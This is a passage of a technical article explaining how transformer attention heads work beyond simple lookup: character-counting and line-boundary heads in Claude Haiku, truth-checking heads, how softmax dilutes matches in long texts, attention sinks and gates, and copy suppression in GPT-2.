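Gurnee and colleagues conclude from this that a one-dimensional code gives no natural threshold, which is slightly too strong. The residual stream also contains directions that are the same for all newlines, and a head could compute $c - w$ by combining these with the two numbers. This score never peaks at a chosen distance from the end of the line, but it rises steadily as the end approaches, and another position with a fixed score could supply the threshold.

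Their second argument is more convincing. If 150 counts lie along one direction, either neighbouring counts are so close that noise hides the difference, or the vector for 150 is far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale vectors before each layer, which removes much of the difference in length. On a curve, the vectors for all counts can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. Even with the curve, the model's estimate is imprecise after layer 1, where probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters.

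The score from one boundary head also leaves the remaining distance ambiguous. In the two-dimensional version, the score is 0.98 both when 10 characters remain and when none remain. A second head that rotates by 15 characters instead of 5 scores 0.98 when 10 remain and 0.87 when none remain, so the two scores together distinguish the cases. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others with different offsets. Haiku has several sets of about three boundary heads, in different layers.

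In one such set, the first head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's outputs lie almost along a line, as one would expect if the head writes much the same content in varying amounts. The sum of the three heads' outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the counts of characters remaining are evenly spaced.

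Softmax turns each comparison score into an attention weight. If a head multiplies the one-circle score by 10 and the only other position has a fixed score of 8, the newline gets 88% of the weight when 5 characters remain, 42% when 25 remain and 5% when 35 remain. Later layers use these weights as an estimate of the space left. When the researchers replaced this estimate in the aluminum text with the average vector for another distance, the probability of a newline changed accordingly.

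In its late layers, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular sets of dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. Such a boundary, fitted to averages and tested on real text, had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a place that needed a newline above one that didn't in 91% of random pairs. The remaining errors come partly from the boundary, which uses only three dimensions, and partly from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

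Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to cause mistakes. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in git diffs (records of changes to code). Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the length of the line drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character insertions they tested had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and the more attention an insertion drew from these heads, the more it tended to lower the probability of a newline. These results support the claim that the model depends on these heads, but they leave open how it combines the widths of several earlier lines.

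### Checks on open models

The weights of Claude Haiku 3.5 are not public, so independent researchers have looked for the same representation in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest check. They wrapped web text at widths of up to 300 characters and found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the character count on a low-dimensional helix, a curve like a coiled spring. The model was fairly poor at placing newlines, missing the right position by 13.5 characters on average.

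Todd and colleagues then added a small set of weights to an early layer and trained them only to move the vectors for each count towards an ideal helix, with no reward for predicting the right token. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct outputs. Improving the curve improved the line breaks, which is good evidence that the curve matters for behaviour. But copying the improved curve into the original model did not reproduce the gain, so the training must also have changed something outside the curve.

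In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer from scratch to break lines at one fixed width. The counting curve appeared at about the same time as accurate line breaks. Removing the dimensions that encode the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve took shape. The experiment is causal, but a model trained only to break lines may use its dimensions for little else.

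T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers more models but gives weaker evidence. With text wrapped at 150 characters, the GPT-2 models correctly predicted only 12% to 20% of newlines. Pythia-410m reached 64%, although it is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, and Gemma-2-9B reached 78%. In the models that did well, three dimensions captured over 90% of the variation among the average vectors for the different positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, these averages turned by 1.94 degrees per character in the plane of the two main dimensions, close to the invented figure of 2 degrees above.

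But every line had the same maximum width, so the number of characters already written almost determined the number remaining, and the vectors could represent either quantity. A full turn also took about 155 characters, so the angle may reflect the chosen width. A model could also predict line breaks poorly even when the position could be read from its vectors. A linear probe worked slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m (R² of 0.74 and 0.72), but Pythia-160m predicted only 36% of newlines correctly.

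*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tested whether heads also reshape other ordered quantities: bracket depth, indentation, positions in tables and the size of numbers. For each head, it measured how much the query matrix changes the distances between the average vectors. A score of 0 means that the matrix preserves the pattern of distances. The highest scores for indentation were 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 and 0.33 in two Gemma models. For bracket depth, no head in any of the three models scored above 0.13.

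In Qwen3-4B, the heads that changed the indentation vectors most kept the levels roughly in order, but the heads that changed the number-size vectors most scrambled the order of the sizes. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a head makes an ordered comparison. Bassi and Tomar also left out the key matrix, so their scores measure how a head rearranges values, not whether it compares them with anything. They concede that they didn't test whether changing these vectors affects the models' output.

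Together, these experiments make it likely that counting on a curve is common in language models. They provide much less evidence about the comparison with the line width, and the original study of Haiku is still the main support for it.

### Checking whether a statement is true

Haiku also has heads that compare meanings. Kamath and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question, whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and when "red" replaced "yellow", it answered "No". The researchers expected the model to do something like retrieve the colour of bananas first and then compare it with the colour in the question, as a model working by lookup might, but they found no clear evidence of this.

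They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour word back to "banana". Concordance heads do so when the colour suits a banana, and discordance heads when it does not. The feature-pair method described earlier shows that the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" does the opposite. If the concordance score were 3 for yellow and −3 for red, and the only other position scored 0, the weight on "banana" would be 95% for yellow and 5% for red.

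Both groups read fairly similar information at "banana", including general features of nouns and some features of bananas. The concordance heads turn it into a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". The discordance heads turn it into a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". The two cases therefore differ mainly in which heads attend to "banana".

To test this, the researchers took the question about yellow and changed the query-side input to these heads, adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one, but left the vector at "banana" unchanged. The concordance heads attended to "banana" less, the discordance heads attended to it more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head from either group also reversed the answer.

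It took a stronger intervention on the concordance heads to change "No" to "Yes" than on the discordance heads to change "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that each concordance head checks a different aspect of a statement, so several heads must detect a match before the model answers "Yes", while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No". People can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product, because the number is far too large.

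The same heads responded when the model was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. They attended from "23" to the second number in the sum. At "23", the query contained a feature for numbers 5 apart. Paired with "5" in the key, this feature raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. When the sum was 18 + 6, the effects reversed and the model answered "No". Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model had first calculated the correct total. It seems to have detected that 18 and 23 are 5 apart and compared that difference with the second number.

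The weights themselves offer some support that does not depend on feature labels. An eigenvector of a head's QK matrix $W$ is a direction $e$ for which $We = \lambda e$, where the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $e$ has length 1, and the vectors at the query and key positions extend along it by $a$ and $b$, this direction contributes

$$(ae)^T W (be) = \lambda\, ab$$

to the score, before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. When $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, a positive eigenvalue raises the score and a negative one lowers it. The eigenvalues of the concordance heads were mostly positive and those of the discordance heads mostly negative, as one would expect if the first group responds to agreement and the second to disagreement. The test is crude, because "yellow" and "banana" need not lie along any one eigenvector, and it does not identify the properties that the heads check.

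The causal evidence for these heads is strong on the banana question, but two examples are too few to show how general the mechanism is. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and don't know which other properties the heads can check.

### Attending to what does not belong

The head that gives its highest scores to cities outside the query's country also depends on disagreement. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. The tokens it attended from and to most strongly were mainly names of places, with some of people and teams, which at first suggested that it linked related names. But in one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", the team he is better known for.

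The researchers then wrote sentences with one item that belonged and one that did not. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They also generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, although one was elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If location had no effect on the head's attention, the figure would be about 20%.

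The cosine similarities given earlier were −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and 0.01 for other cities. The head therefore singles out a foreign city mainly by lowering the scores of the country's own cities, and it barely raises the foreign city's score. If the head multiplied these similarities by 10, the foreign city would score 0.1 and the other four would each score −4.7, so softmax would give the foreign city about 97% of the weight shared among the five.

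On ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to see. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The two tokens have no obvious connection, but the strongest contribution to the score came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambian feature at "a". This is an example of key composition, which the tokens alone would not reveal.

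When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. This fits same-set suppression, since the query now came from the same set as the key. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. That is well above Zambia's figure but less than a third of Ivory Coast's, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original attention.

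The two experiments also differ in that the odd item out received the attention in the lists but did the attending in the passage about Zambia. Luger and colleagues think both results belong to a broader behaviour that they only partly understand. Some of the head's other examples do not involve places, and in others it attends between places in the same region. The experiments with lists establish only one of the things the head does.

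### Are these still lookups?

A defender of the lookup picture could reply that all of these heads still find a key that fits the query, but with unusual matching rules. Databases can search for records that fall within a numerical range or lack some property, and can report just whether such a record exists. A boundary head could then be searching for a line slightly longer than the current one, and a discordance head could be testing for an object that lacks the stated colour.

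This reply is consistent with the formula, because any learned bilinear function can count as a matching rule. But anyone who accepts it has to give up the idea that a match means similarity or relevance, since neither would lead us to expect "Europe" to attend to Zambia.

Accepting the reply also means giving up the idea that the useful information is what the head retrieves. When a retrieval head copies the name of a park from a document, changing that name would change the answer. But the value that a boundary head reads at an earlier newline stays the same as the model writes the next line, because in a model that reads from left to right, later tokens cannot affect the vector at an earlier position. Only the attention weight on that newline can change, and that change signals that the line is running out of space.

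## What softmax does when there is no single match

The lookup picture's second claim is that softmax picks out one position or a few. Whether it does depends on how far the highest score exceeds the others and on how many others there are. In some heads, spreading attention evenly is useful, and many heads put most of their weight on a token that contributes almost nothing.

### How length dilutes a match

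Suppose one key in a text of $n$ positions matches the query, and its score is higher by $d$ than the scores of the other $n-1$ positions, which are all equal. Softmax depends only on differences, so we can subtract the rivals' score from every score. Each rival's exponential is then 1 and the match's is $e^d$, which gives the match the weight

$$a = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}$$

| Positions in the text | Lead of 8 | Lead of 12 | Lead of 16 |
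|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

If the matching token's score is 8 higher than every other token's, its exponential is about 3,000 times as large as any one of theirs. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the match gets three quarters of the weight. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the other tokens together get more than 30 times as much weight as the match, even though each one matches as poorly as before.

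If $d$ is the largest possible gap between any two of a head's scores, the same formula gives the most weight any position can get, because no other position can score more than $d$ below it. A trained head has such a largest gap, however long the text, because the model rescales vectors before each attention layer. This limits the lengths of queries and keys, and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths. Every weight must therefore shrink towards zero as the text grows. Veličković and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Softmax Is Not Enough*. They show that even when the task is just to find the largest item, a trained head's attention must spread out as the number of items grows. The index lookup in *The Transformer Cookbook* avoids this limit only because its keys contain the square of the position, which can grow indefinitely.

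The limit may matter only for very long texts, because the lead a head needs grows logarithmically with the text's length. Some retrieval heads work on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, so training can evidently produce large enough leads.

A signal can also survive a small weight. If the match has a weight of 0.03 among 100,000 positions, and the rivals' values are unrelated, each with a typical size of 1 in any given direction, their average has a typical size of only about 0.003. The match's contribution is still about ten times as large as this noise, and later layers could in principle amplify it. But anything the rivals' values have in common does not average out, and the signal is faint compared with everything else in the residual stream.

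### Limiting the number of rivals

One way to avoid dilution is to include fewer positions in the softmax. Models with learned indexers do this, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly simple version. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, and its indexer gives each block the highest score of any token in it. The main heads then attend to only 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.

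The softmax in the main heads therefore never covers more than 2,048 positions. With a lead of 8, a match in one of the chosen blocks would get at least 59% of the weight, however long the text is. Choosing blocks by rank avoids dilution because low-scoring blocks can't push a high-scoring one down the list, however many there are. Scoring each block by its best token rather than its average keeps 127 irrelevant neighbours from hiding one match. The remaining risk is that a longer text contains more blocks that might outscore the right one by chance.

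Lai and colleagues trained a model with 109 billion parameters in this way, and it performed about as well on benchmarks as one with full attention. At a million tokens, it needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token. They present the method as a way to save computation and do not test whether dilution harmed the full-attention model.

### Dilution as a counter

A head can also use the arithmetic that weakens a lookup to count tokens. Suppose a head gives no weight to anything before the last newline, and the newline's exponential is 10 times as large as that of each token after it. After $t$ tokens, the newline's weight is $10/(10+t)$, which is 0.67 after 5 tokens, 0.50 after 10 and 0.33 after 20. Any component with access to this weight can therefore compute the number of tokens in the line so far.

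Claude Haiku 3.5 uses a more elaborate version of this to count the characters in a line. Its boundary heads then compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues traced the count to heads in the first two layers. Each of these heads attends almost entirely to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The heads switch at different distances from the newline. One first-layer head, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over roughly the previous four to eight tokens.

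The OV circuit converts this pattern into an estimate. Take an invented head that attends to the newline for 4 tokens and can then spread its attention over up to 8, in text where a token has 4 characters on average:

- With all its weight on the newline, the head raises the estimate for about 4 × 4 = 16 characters.
- With no weight on the newline, the current token must be at least 12 tokens into the line, so the head raises the estimate for about 12 × 4 = 48 characters.
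- Between these two cases, the output is a mixture of the two.
- If the tokens that receive attention are longer or shorter than average, the head corrects the estimate up or down.

One such head mainly separates the start of a line from the rest. Several heads whose outputs change at different points together cover the whole line. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and only the sum of the outputs forms the curve that represents the count. The five most important first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads improve the estimate because they use the first layer's count as well as the lengths of the tokens.

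These heads are a counterexample to the claim that softmax selects a single token. No one token in the line is the match, and each contributes a little to the result. A weight of 0.9 on the newline means only that the line has just begun, because the newline contains no information about the tokens that follow it.

This account makes sense of the disruption that "@@" causes. In a git diff, the characters after "@@" may need to be counted from there rather than from the last newline, so a head benefits from treating "@@" as another starting point.

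Gurnee and colleagues found the same effect when they asked the model directly which of two texts was shorter. Inserting "@@" biased the model towards the text that contained it, whichever order the options came in. But if the part after "@@" was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text, as we would expect if it measured from "@@" onwards. The attention patterns they show come from heads that attend from one newline to the previous one, and these heads measure finished lines. The model uses a partly different set of heads for the line in progress, and the evidence for those is less direct.

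### Rules about absence and number

Competition between positions can also make a head respond when something is missing from the text. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, researchers at Princeton trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and looked for rules that predict when each output feature is active. Each rule depends on an attention score, which measures how strongly a query feature attends to a key feature, and a value score, which measures how much the attended feature activates the output feature.

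If both scores are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature is active at "then" when "If" came earlier in the text. Such a rule is easy to describe as a lookup. About 100 of these rules described most features well, though the results were worse in later layers. The test was fairly lenient because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with random texts that did not activate it, and random texts rarely come close to fitting a rule.

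An absence rule adds a distractor, a key that receives more attention than the usual key but has a negative value score. For example, one first-layer feature is active at "com" when the text contains "://", as at the end of a web address, but inactive if the address also contains "twitter".

| Key | Attention score with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

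The value score for "twitter" is barely negative, so the token must suppress the feature mainly by taking weight away from "://". Suppose the attention scores are 3 for "://" and 4 for "twitter", and the exponentials of all other tokens' scores sum to 1. Adding "twitter" would then reduce the weight on "://" from 95% to 27%.

In a test of this effect, adding the distracting token to the beginning of texts that activated a first-layer feature weakened the feature, and adding more copies weakened it further. The paper gives the share of first-layer features with a distractor as over a fourth in one place and over a third in another. Distractors become more common in later layers. But only between 5% and 25% of the texts that contain the usual pair of features also contain the distractor, so many absence rules rarely have an effect.

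A strict lookup could also follow an absence rule. "Twitter" is the better match, so the head would return that word's nearly empty value and the feature would stay inactive. This case is therefore consistent with the selection claim. But the rule does undermine the usual way of labelling features, because texts in which the feature is active won't show that it depends on a missing word.

Rules that depend on how often a token occurs are harder to reconcile with selection. The researchers found a feature in GPT-2's first layer that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. To see how this can happen, suppose the exponential of each "games" score is 10 and the exponentials for all other tokens add up to 30. One occurrence gets 25% of the weight, two get 40% together and three get 50%. If all occurrences have similar values, the output grows with their number, and a feature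 with a threshold at 45% would become active at the third. A strict lookup would return the same value for one "games" as for three.

A head can also compare the counts of two kinds of token, as in a construction the paper cites from earlier work, where a head checks parentheses by comparing the numbers of opening and closing ones. If each opening parenthesis has the value 1 and each closing one −1, attending evenly to six opening and four closing ones gives an average of 0.2, and the positive sign means that some are still open. The researchers isolated only a few counting rules in GPT-2 and did not measure how common they are, so Haiku's character count is the stronger evidence that trained heads use averages in this way.

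### Where the weight goes when nothing fits

Softmax weights must add up to 1, so softmax has no equivalent of a database query that returns no results. In many models, a head with nothing useful to add therefore puts most of its weight on an attention sink, usually the first token.

The first token is a convenient choice because every later token can attend to it. It is also a stable target, because a model that reads from left to right computes the first token's vector without any information about the rest of the text. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this effect in the smallest GPT-2. In texts of 40 tokens, the tokens in the second half gave the first position 56% of their attention on average, across all heads in eight of the twelve layers. If they had attended equally to every available position, the first would have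 received less than 5%.

They also worked out how the model does this. GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector $b_Q$, called a bias, to every query. This adds $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$ to the score of position $j$ (before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$), whatever the query is. This term is unusually large at the first position. The MLP in the first layer turns the first position's code into a vector with a few very large entries, and the key matrices of later heads turn those entries into keys that point in the same direction as the bias.

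| Change to the model | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's code | 0.017 |
| Swap the two positions' codes after the first MLP has processed them | 0.035 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Stop keys from reading the very large entries | 0.367 |
| Stop keys from reading three random entries | 0.563 |

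The sink depends on the position and hardly at all on the token there. Its high score comes from a constant bias rather than a match with anything in the query. However, this mechanism requires a query bias, and many models have sinks without one, so it cannot explain sinks in every model. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks through different circuits.

The sink gives a head a threshold, which softmax alone lacks. A key gets substantial weight only if its score is close to or above the sink's. If the sink scores 8 and all positions other than the sink and one key get negligible weight, that key gets 12% of the weight when it scores 6 and 88% when it scores 10.

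Some heads cross this threshold only in particular kinds of text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head in Llama-2-7B that Guo and colleagues described in 2024 and called an active-dormant head. Its attention patterns vary on computer code, while on Wikipedia articles it puts nearly all of its weight on the first position. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B switches in a similar way from one token to the next, attending to the start of the text unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

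Sinks of this kind are consistent with the lookup picture. They add a default entry that the head returns when no other entry scores highly enough, and the head can still do an ordinary lookup when one does.

### A proof that some heads need a sink

Ran-Milo shows that sinks are unavoidable for at least one simple task, so a better training procedure could not remove them in every case. In this task, each text begins with a marker that carries no content, and every other token carries random numbers. One of the tokens after the marker, chosen at random, is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero.

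The theorem concerns models with one softmax head. If such a model's worst error on this task is small enough, then with high probability it puts nearly all its weight on the start marker at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the head often gives ordinary tokens a noticeable weight at positions where it must output zero.
2. Many of those tokens must then have values close to zero. The head cannot rely on different values cancelling out, because it must also output zero in very short texts, where there is almost nothing to cancel.
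3. At the trigger, the head has to average the same tokens using the same value matrix. Take two of the tokens with near-zero values, and put each in a text that consists of the start marker, the token and the trigger. The correct outputs differ by half the difference between the two tokens.
4. The head's actual outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's own value they contain, so any difference lies along one direction. For a suitable pair of tokens, the correct difference points elsewhere, and the head must make a large error on at least one text.

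The start marker avoids this conflict because it has no content to average, so its value can be zero without harming the output at the trigger.

ReLU attention does not need a sink here. It replaces the exponentials with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, and does not require the attention weights to add up to 1. A head can then give every token zero weight unless the current token is the trigger. Ran-Milo gives explicit model weights that solve the task perfectly without attending to the start marker. The construction divides scores by the number of tokens because ReLU attention cannot compute an average by itself.

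As expected, in experiments with texts of 16 tokens, trained softmax heads at positions other than the trigger put almost all their weight on the start marker, while ReLU heads solved the task about as well with almost no weight there. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink forms somewhere. In one trained model with four layers of four heads, a head in the last layer had no sink, although other heads did.

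The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Its task requires an output of exactly zero almost everywhere, whereas a real head may be able to add a little noise without much harm. The proof also covers only one way of using a head, and it requires the value matrix to preserve every detail of the tokens being averaged. Still, the task resembles what the apostrophe head and the active-dormant head do. For heads like these, penalising attention to the first token could move the sink to another position, head or layer.

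### Switching off and broadcasting

A head that attends mostly to one position, called a sink, may still write something. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that switch a head off from sinks that broadcast by adding the same non-zero vector at many positions. The attention patterns can look identical, so the difference must come from the values.

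If a head puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight on the sink, no value is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value $v_s$ must satisfy

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

For example, suppose the sink gets 95% of the weight, no value vector is longer than 10, and the output is no longer than 0.1. The sink's value vector can then be no longer than 0.63, because the other positions have too little weight to cancel a longer one. In a broadcasting head, the sink's value vector has an ordinary length and the outputs at different positions are nearly multiples of one vector, so a matrix of these outputs has a rank close to 1.

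Fesser and colleagues found both types in DINOv2, a family of transformers that process images. Sinks that switch heads off had values less than a fifth of the usual length and were most common in the early and middle layers. Broadcasting sinks were most common in the deeper layers. The researchers then tested what each type does by changing the values:

| Change | Effect at switch-off sinks | Effect at broadcasting sinks |
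|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Small | Large |
| Use the same head's sink value from another image | Small | Fairly small |
| Use the value of an ordinary position | Large | Large |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large | Large |

If swapping in a sink's value from another image works almost as well, most of what the sink contributes is the same for every image, so the head adds something closer to a constant than a summary of the picture. A small artificial model did learn to broadcast the content of a chosen token, so the mechanism can carry specific information, but the tests on DINOv2 give little sign that it usually does.

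These experiments used image models, in which every position can attend to every other. In a left-to-right language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a sink at the first token could broadcast only a constant or information about that token. Only a sink at a later position could broadcast a summary.

The available evidence suggests that first-token sinks in language models mainly switch heads off. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's values were close to zero in several models with ordinary attention, and that setting them to exactly zero did almost no harm.

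Broadcasting sinks contradict the lookup picture more seriously than switch-off sinks do, because positions with different queries all receive the same content. The newline in Haiku's counting heads fits neither category well, because its value is not empty and the amount of it that reaches a token depends on the token's distance into the line.

### Learned sinks and gates

If a head needs a way to do nothing, a model's designers can provide one. The open model GPT-OSS adds a learned number $b$ to the softmax, as if there were one more position with that score and a value of zero:

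$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

In some models, the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. Qwen3-Next instead keeps the ordinary softmax and multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position.

Fu and colleagues show that these designs have much in common with an ordinary sink. If the sink's value is zero and its weight is $a_{\text{sink}}$, the head's output is

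$$h_i = (1 - a_{\text{sink}})\; W_O \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the weights that the other positions would have if the sink did not exist. A sink therefore works as a gate with the value $1 - a_{\text{sink}}$. In the earlier example with "Mary", "said" and "she", the scores were 4, 1 and 0. Adding an empty sink with a score of 6 would multiply the head's whole output by 0.13, while a sink with a score of 2 would multiply it by 0.89. In both cases, "Mary" would still provide 94% of whatever weight remained.

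A fixed sink competes with every token in the text, so by the dilution formula, irrelevant tokens can gradually reopen the gate. If $b$ is 8 and every real token scores 0, the gate is 0.25 for 1,000 tokens but 0.97 for 100,000. Training has to produce a larger gap between the sink's score and the tokens' scores to keep the head off in long texts. The gate in Qwen3-Next does not have this problem because its formula does not include the number of tokens.

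Neither GPT-OSS nor Qwen3-Next has the usual first-token sink. Fu and colleagues argue that this also makes matching more precise. In ordinary models, most queries have to point towards the first token's key and the other keys have to point away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Their plots of queries and keys show this division in models with ordinary attention and a more varied spread in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. This evidence is only suggestive, because the plots reduce the vectors to two dimensions and the models differ in many other ways.

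Many heads usually find no match, even in models without an attention sink. When Fu and colleagues averaged the gate values over many tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next all had some heads with high averages and many with very low ones. They also trained models of all three designs from scratch, and in these the imbalance grew early in training and then levelled off.

Gating can also change how a model uses its remaining sinks. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates, the average number of switch-off sinks per image fell from 0.25 to zero, but the average for broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate pathway for sharing information across the whole image and a penalty for doing this through attention, which reduced the average for broadcasting sinks to 0.53.

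The number of sinks was a poor guide to a model's accuracy. The model that used the pathway and penalty without gates had only 0.04 broadcasting sinks per image, but it scored 54.9% on a standard image classification test, compared with 60.2% for the original model. The gated model had by far the most broadcasting sinks and scored 61.0%.

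## What a head writes after it has attended

An attention weight determines how much a position contributes to a head's output, and the OV circuit determines what it contributes. The lookup picture's third claim is that a head passes on the content it finds without changing it. This is roughly true of many heads, but others turn a word into its opposite or successor, and some write a summary of a task that no single word in the text expresses.

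### From attended token to predicted token

Suppose a head puts all its weight on one position, and the vector there contains only the token's own embedding. The OV circuit $W_{OV}$ transforms this vector, and the model's final matrix $W_U$ converts the result into changes in the scores for the next token. If $W_E$ is the table of token vectors, the whole path is one matrix:

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

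Each column of $M$ belongs to one attended token and lists how much attending to it raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need to summarize it.

Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of $M$ to test whether a head copies. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, the combination of tokens in $v$ raises its own scores. For example, if $v$ has positive entries for plural nouns and negative ones for singular nouns, attending to a plural noun might tend to make plural nouns more likely and singular ones less likely. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so a head with mostly positive ones is probably copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a transformer with a single attention layer were copying heads, which agreed with the researchers'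 inspection of the largest entries of $M$.

The test can mislead, as an invented vocabulary of two words shows:

| Change in the score of | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | −1 | 2 |
| "dog" | −3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 2, yet attending to "cat" makes "cat" less likely. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries (here −1 + 4 = 3), so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own scores on average.

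What should count as copying is also unclear. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Other heads complete words that the tokeniser has split. For example, some tokenisers have a single token for "Ralph" after a space but split the name into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier "Ralph" and raises the score of "alph". Most people would still call this copying, even though the predicted token differs from the attended one.

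Olsson and colleagues say the eigenvalue analysis is much more complicated in large models with MLPs, so they define induction heads by their behaviour instead. Later researchers dealt with part of the problem by passing each token's vector through the model's first MLP before applying the OV circuit, because heads in later layers never receive the raw embedding alone.

### Lowering a word that the model already expects

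The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to the correct name and then lower its score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10, and found that it does the same with words of all kinds. In the text "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

1. Earlier layers already predict that "love" will come next, because it occurred before.
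2. The head's query at "and" contains this prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The OV circuit lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights support the second and third steps. The researchers used the direction for predicting a token as the query and compared it with the keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the token's own key scored highest. The match was much weaker when the query represented the token as the current word rather than as a prediction, so the head does not simply attend to repeated words. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own score was among the ten that the OV circuit lowered most when the head attended to that token.

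To measure how much of the head's work this explains, McDougall and colleagues reduced the head to copy suppression alone. At each point in the text, they kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each contribution, they kept only the part that lowered the score of the attended token itself. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

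$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average divergence with the reduced head}}{\text{average divergence with the head's direct effect removed}}$$

Restricting both which tokens the head could use and what it could write gave 76.9%. Restricting only the tokens gave 95.2%, while restricting only the output gave 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part therefore lies in the head's output, which does more than lower one word's score.

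The figure is impressive for a whole training distribution, but the reduced head kept its original attention weights on the tokens that remained, and McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia, but did not work out the mechanism there.

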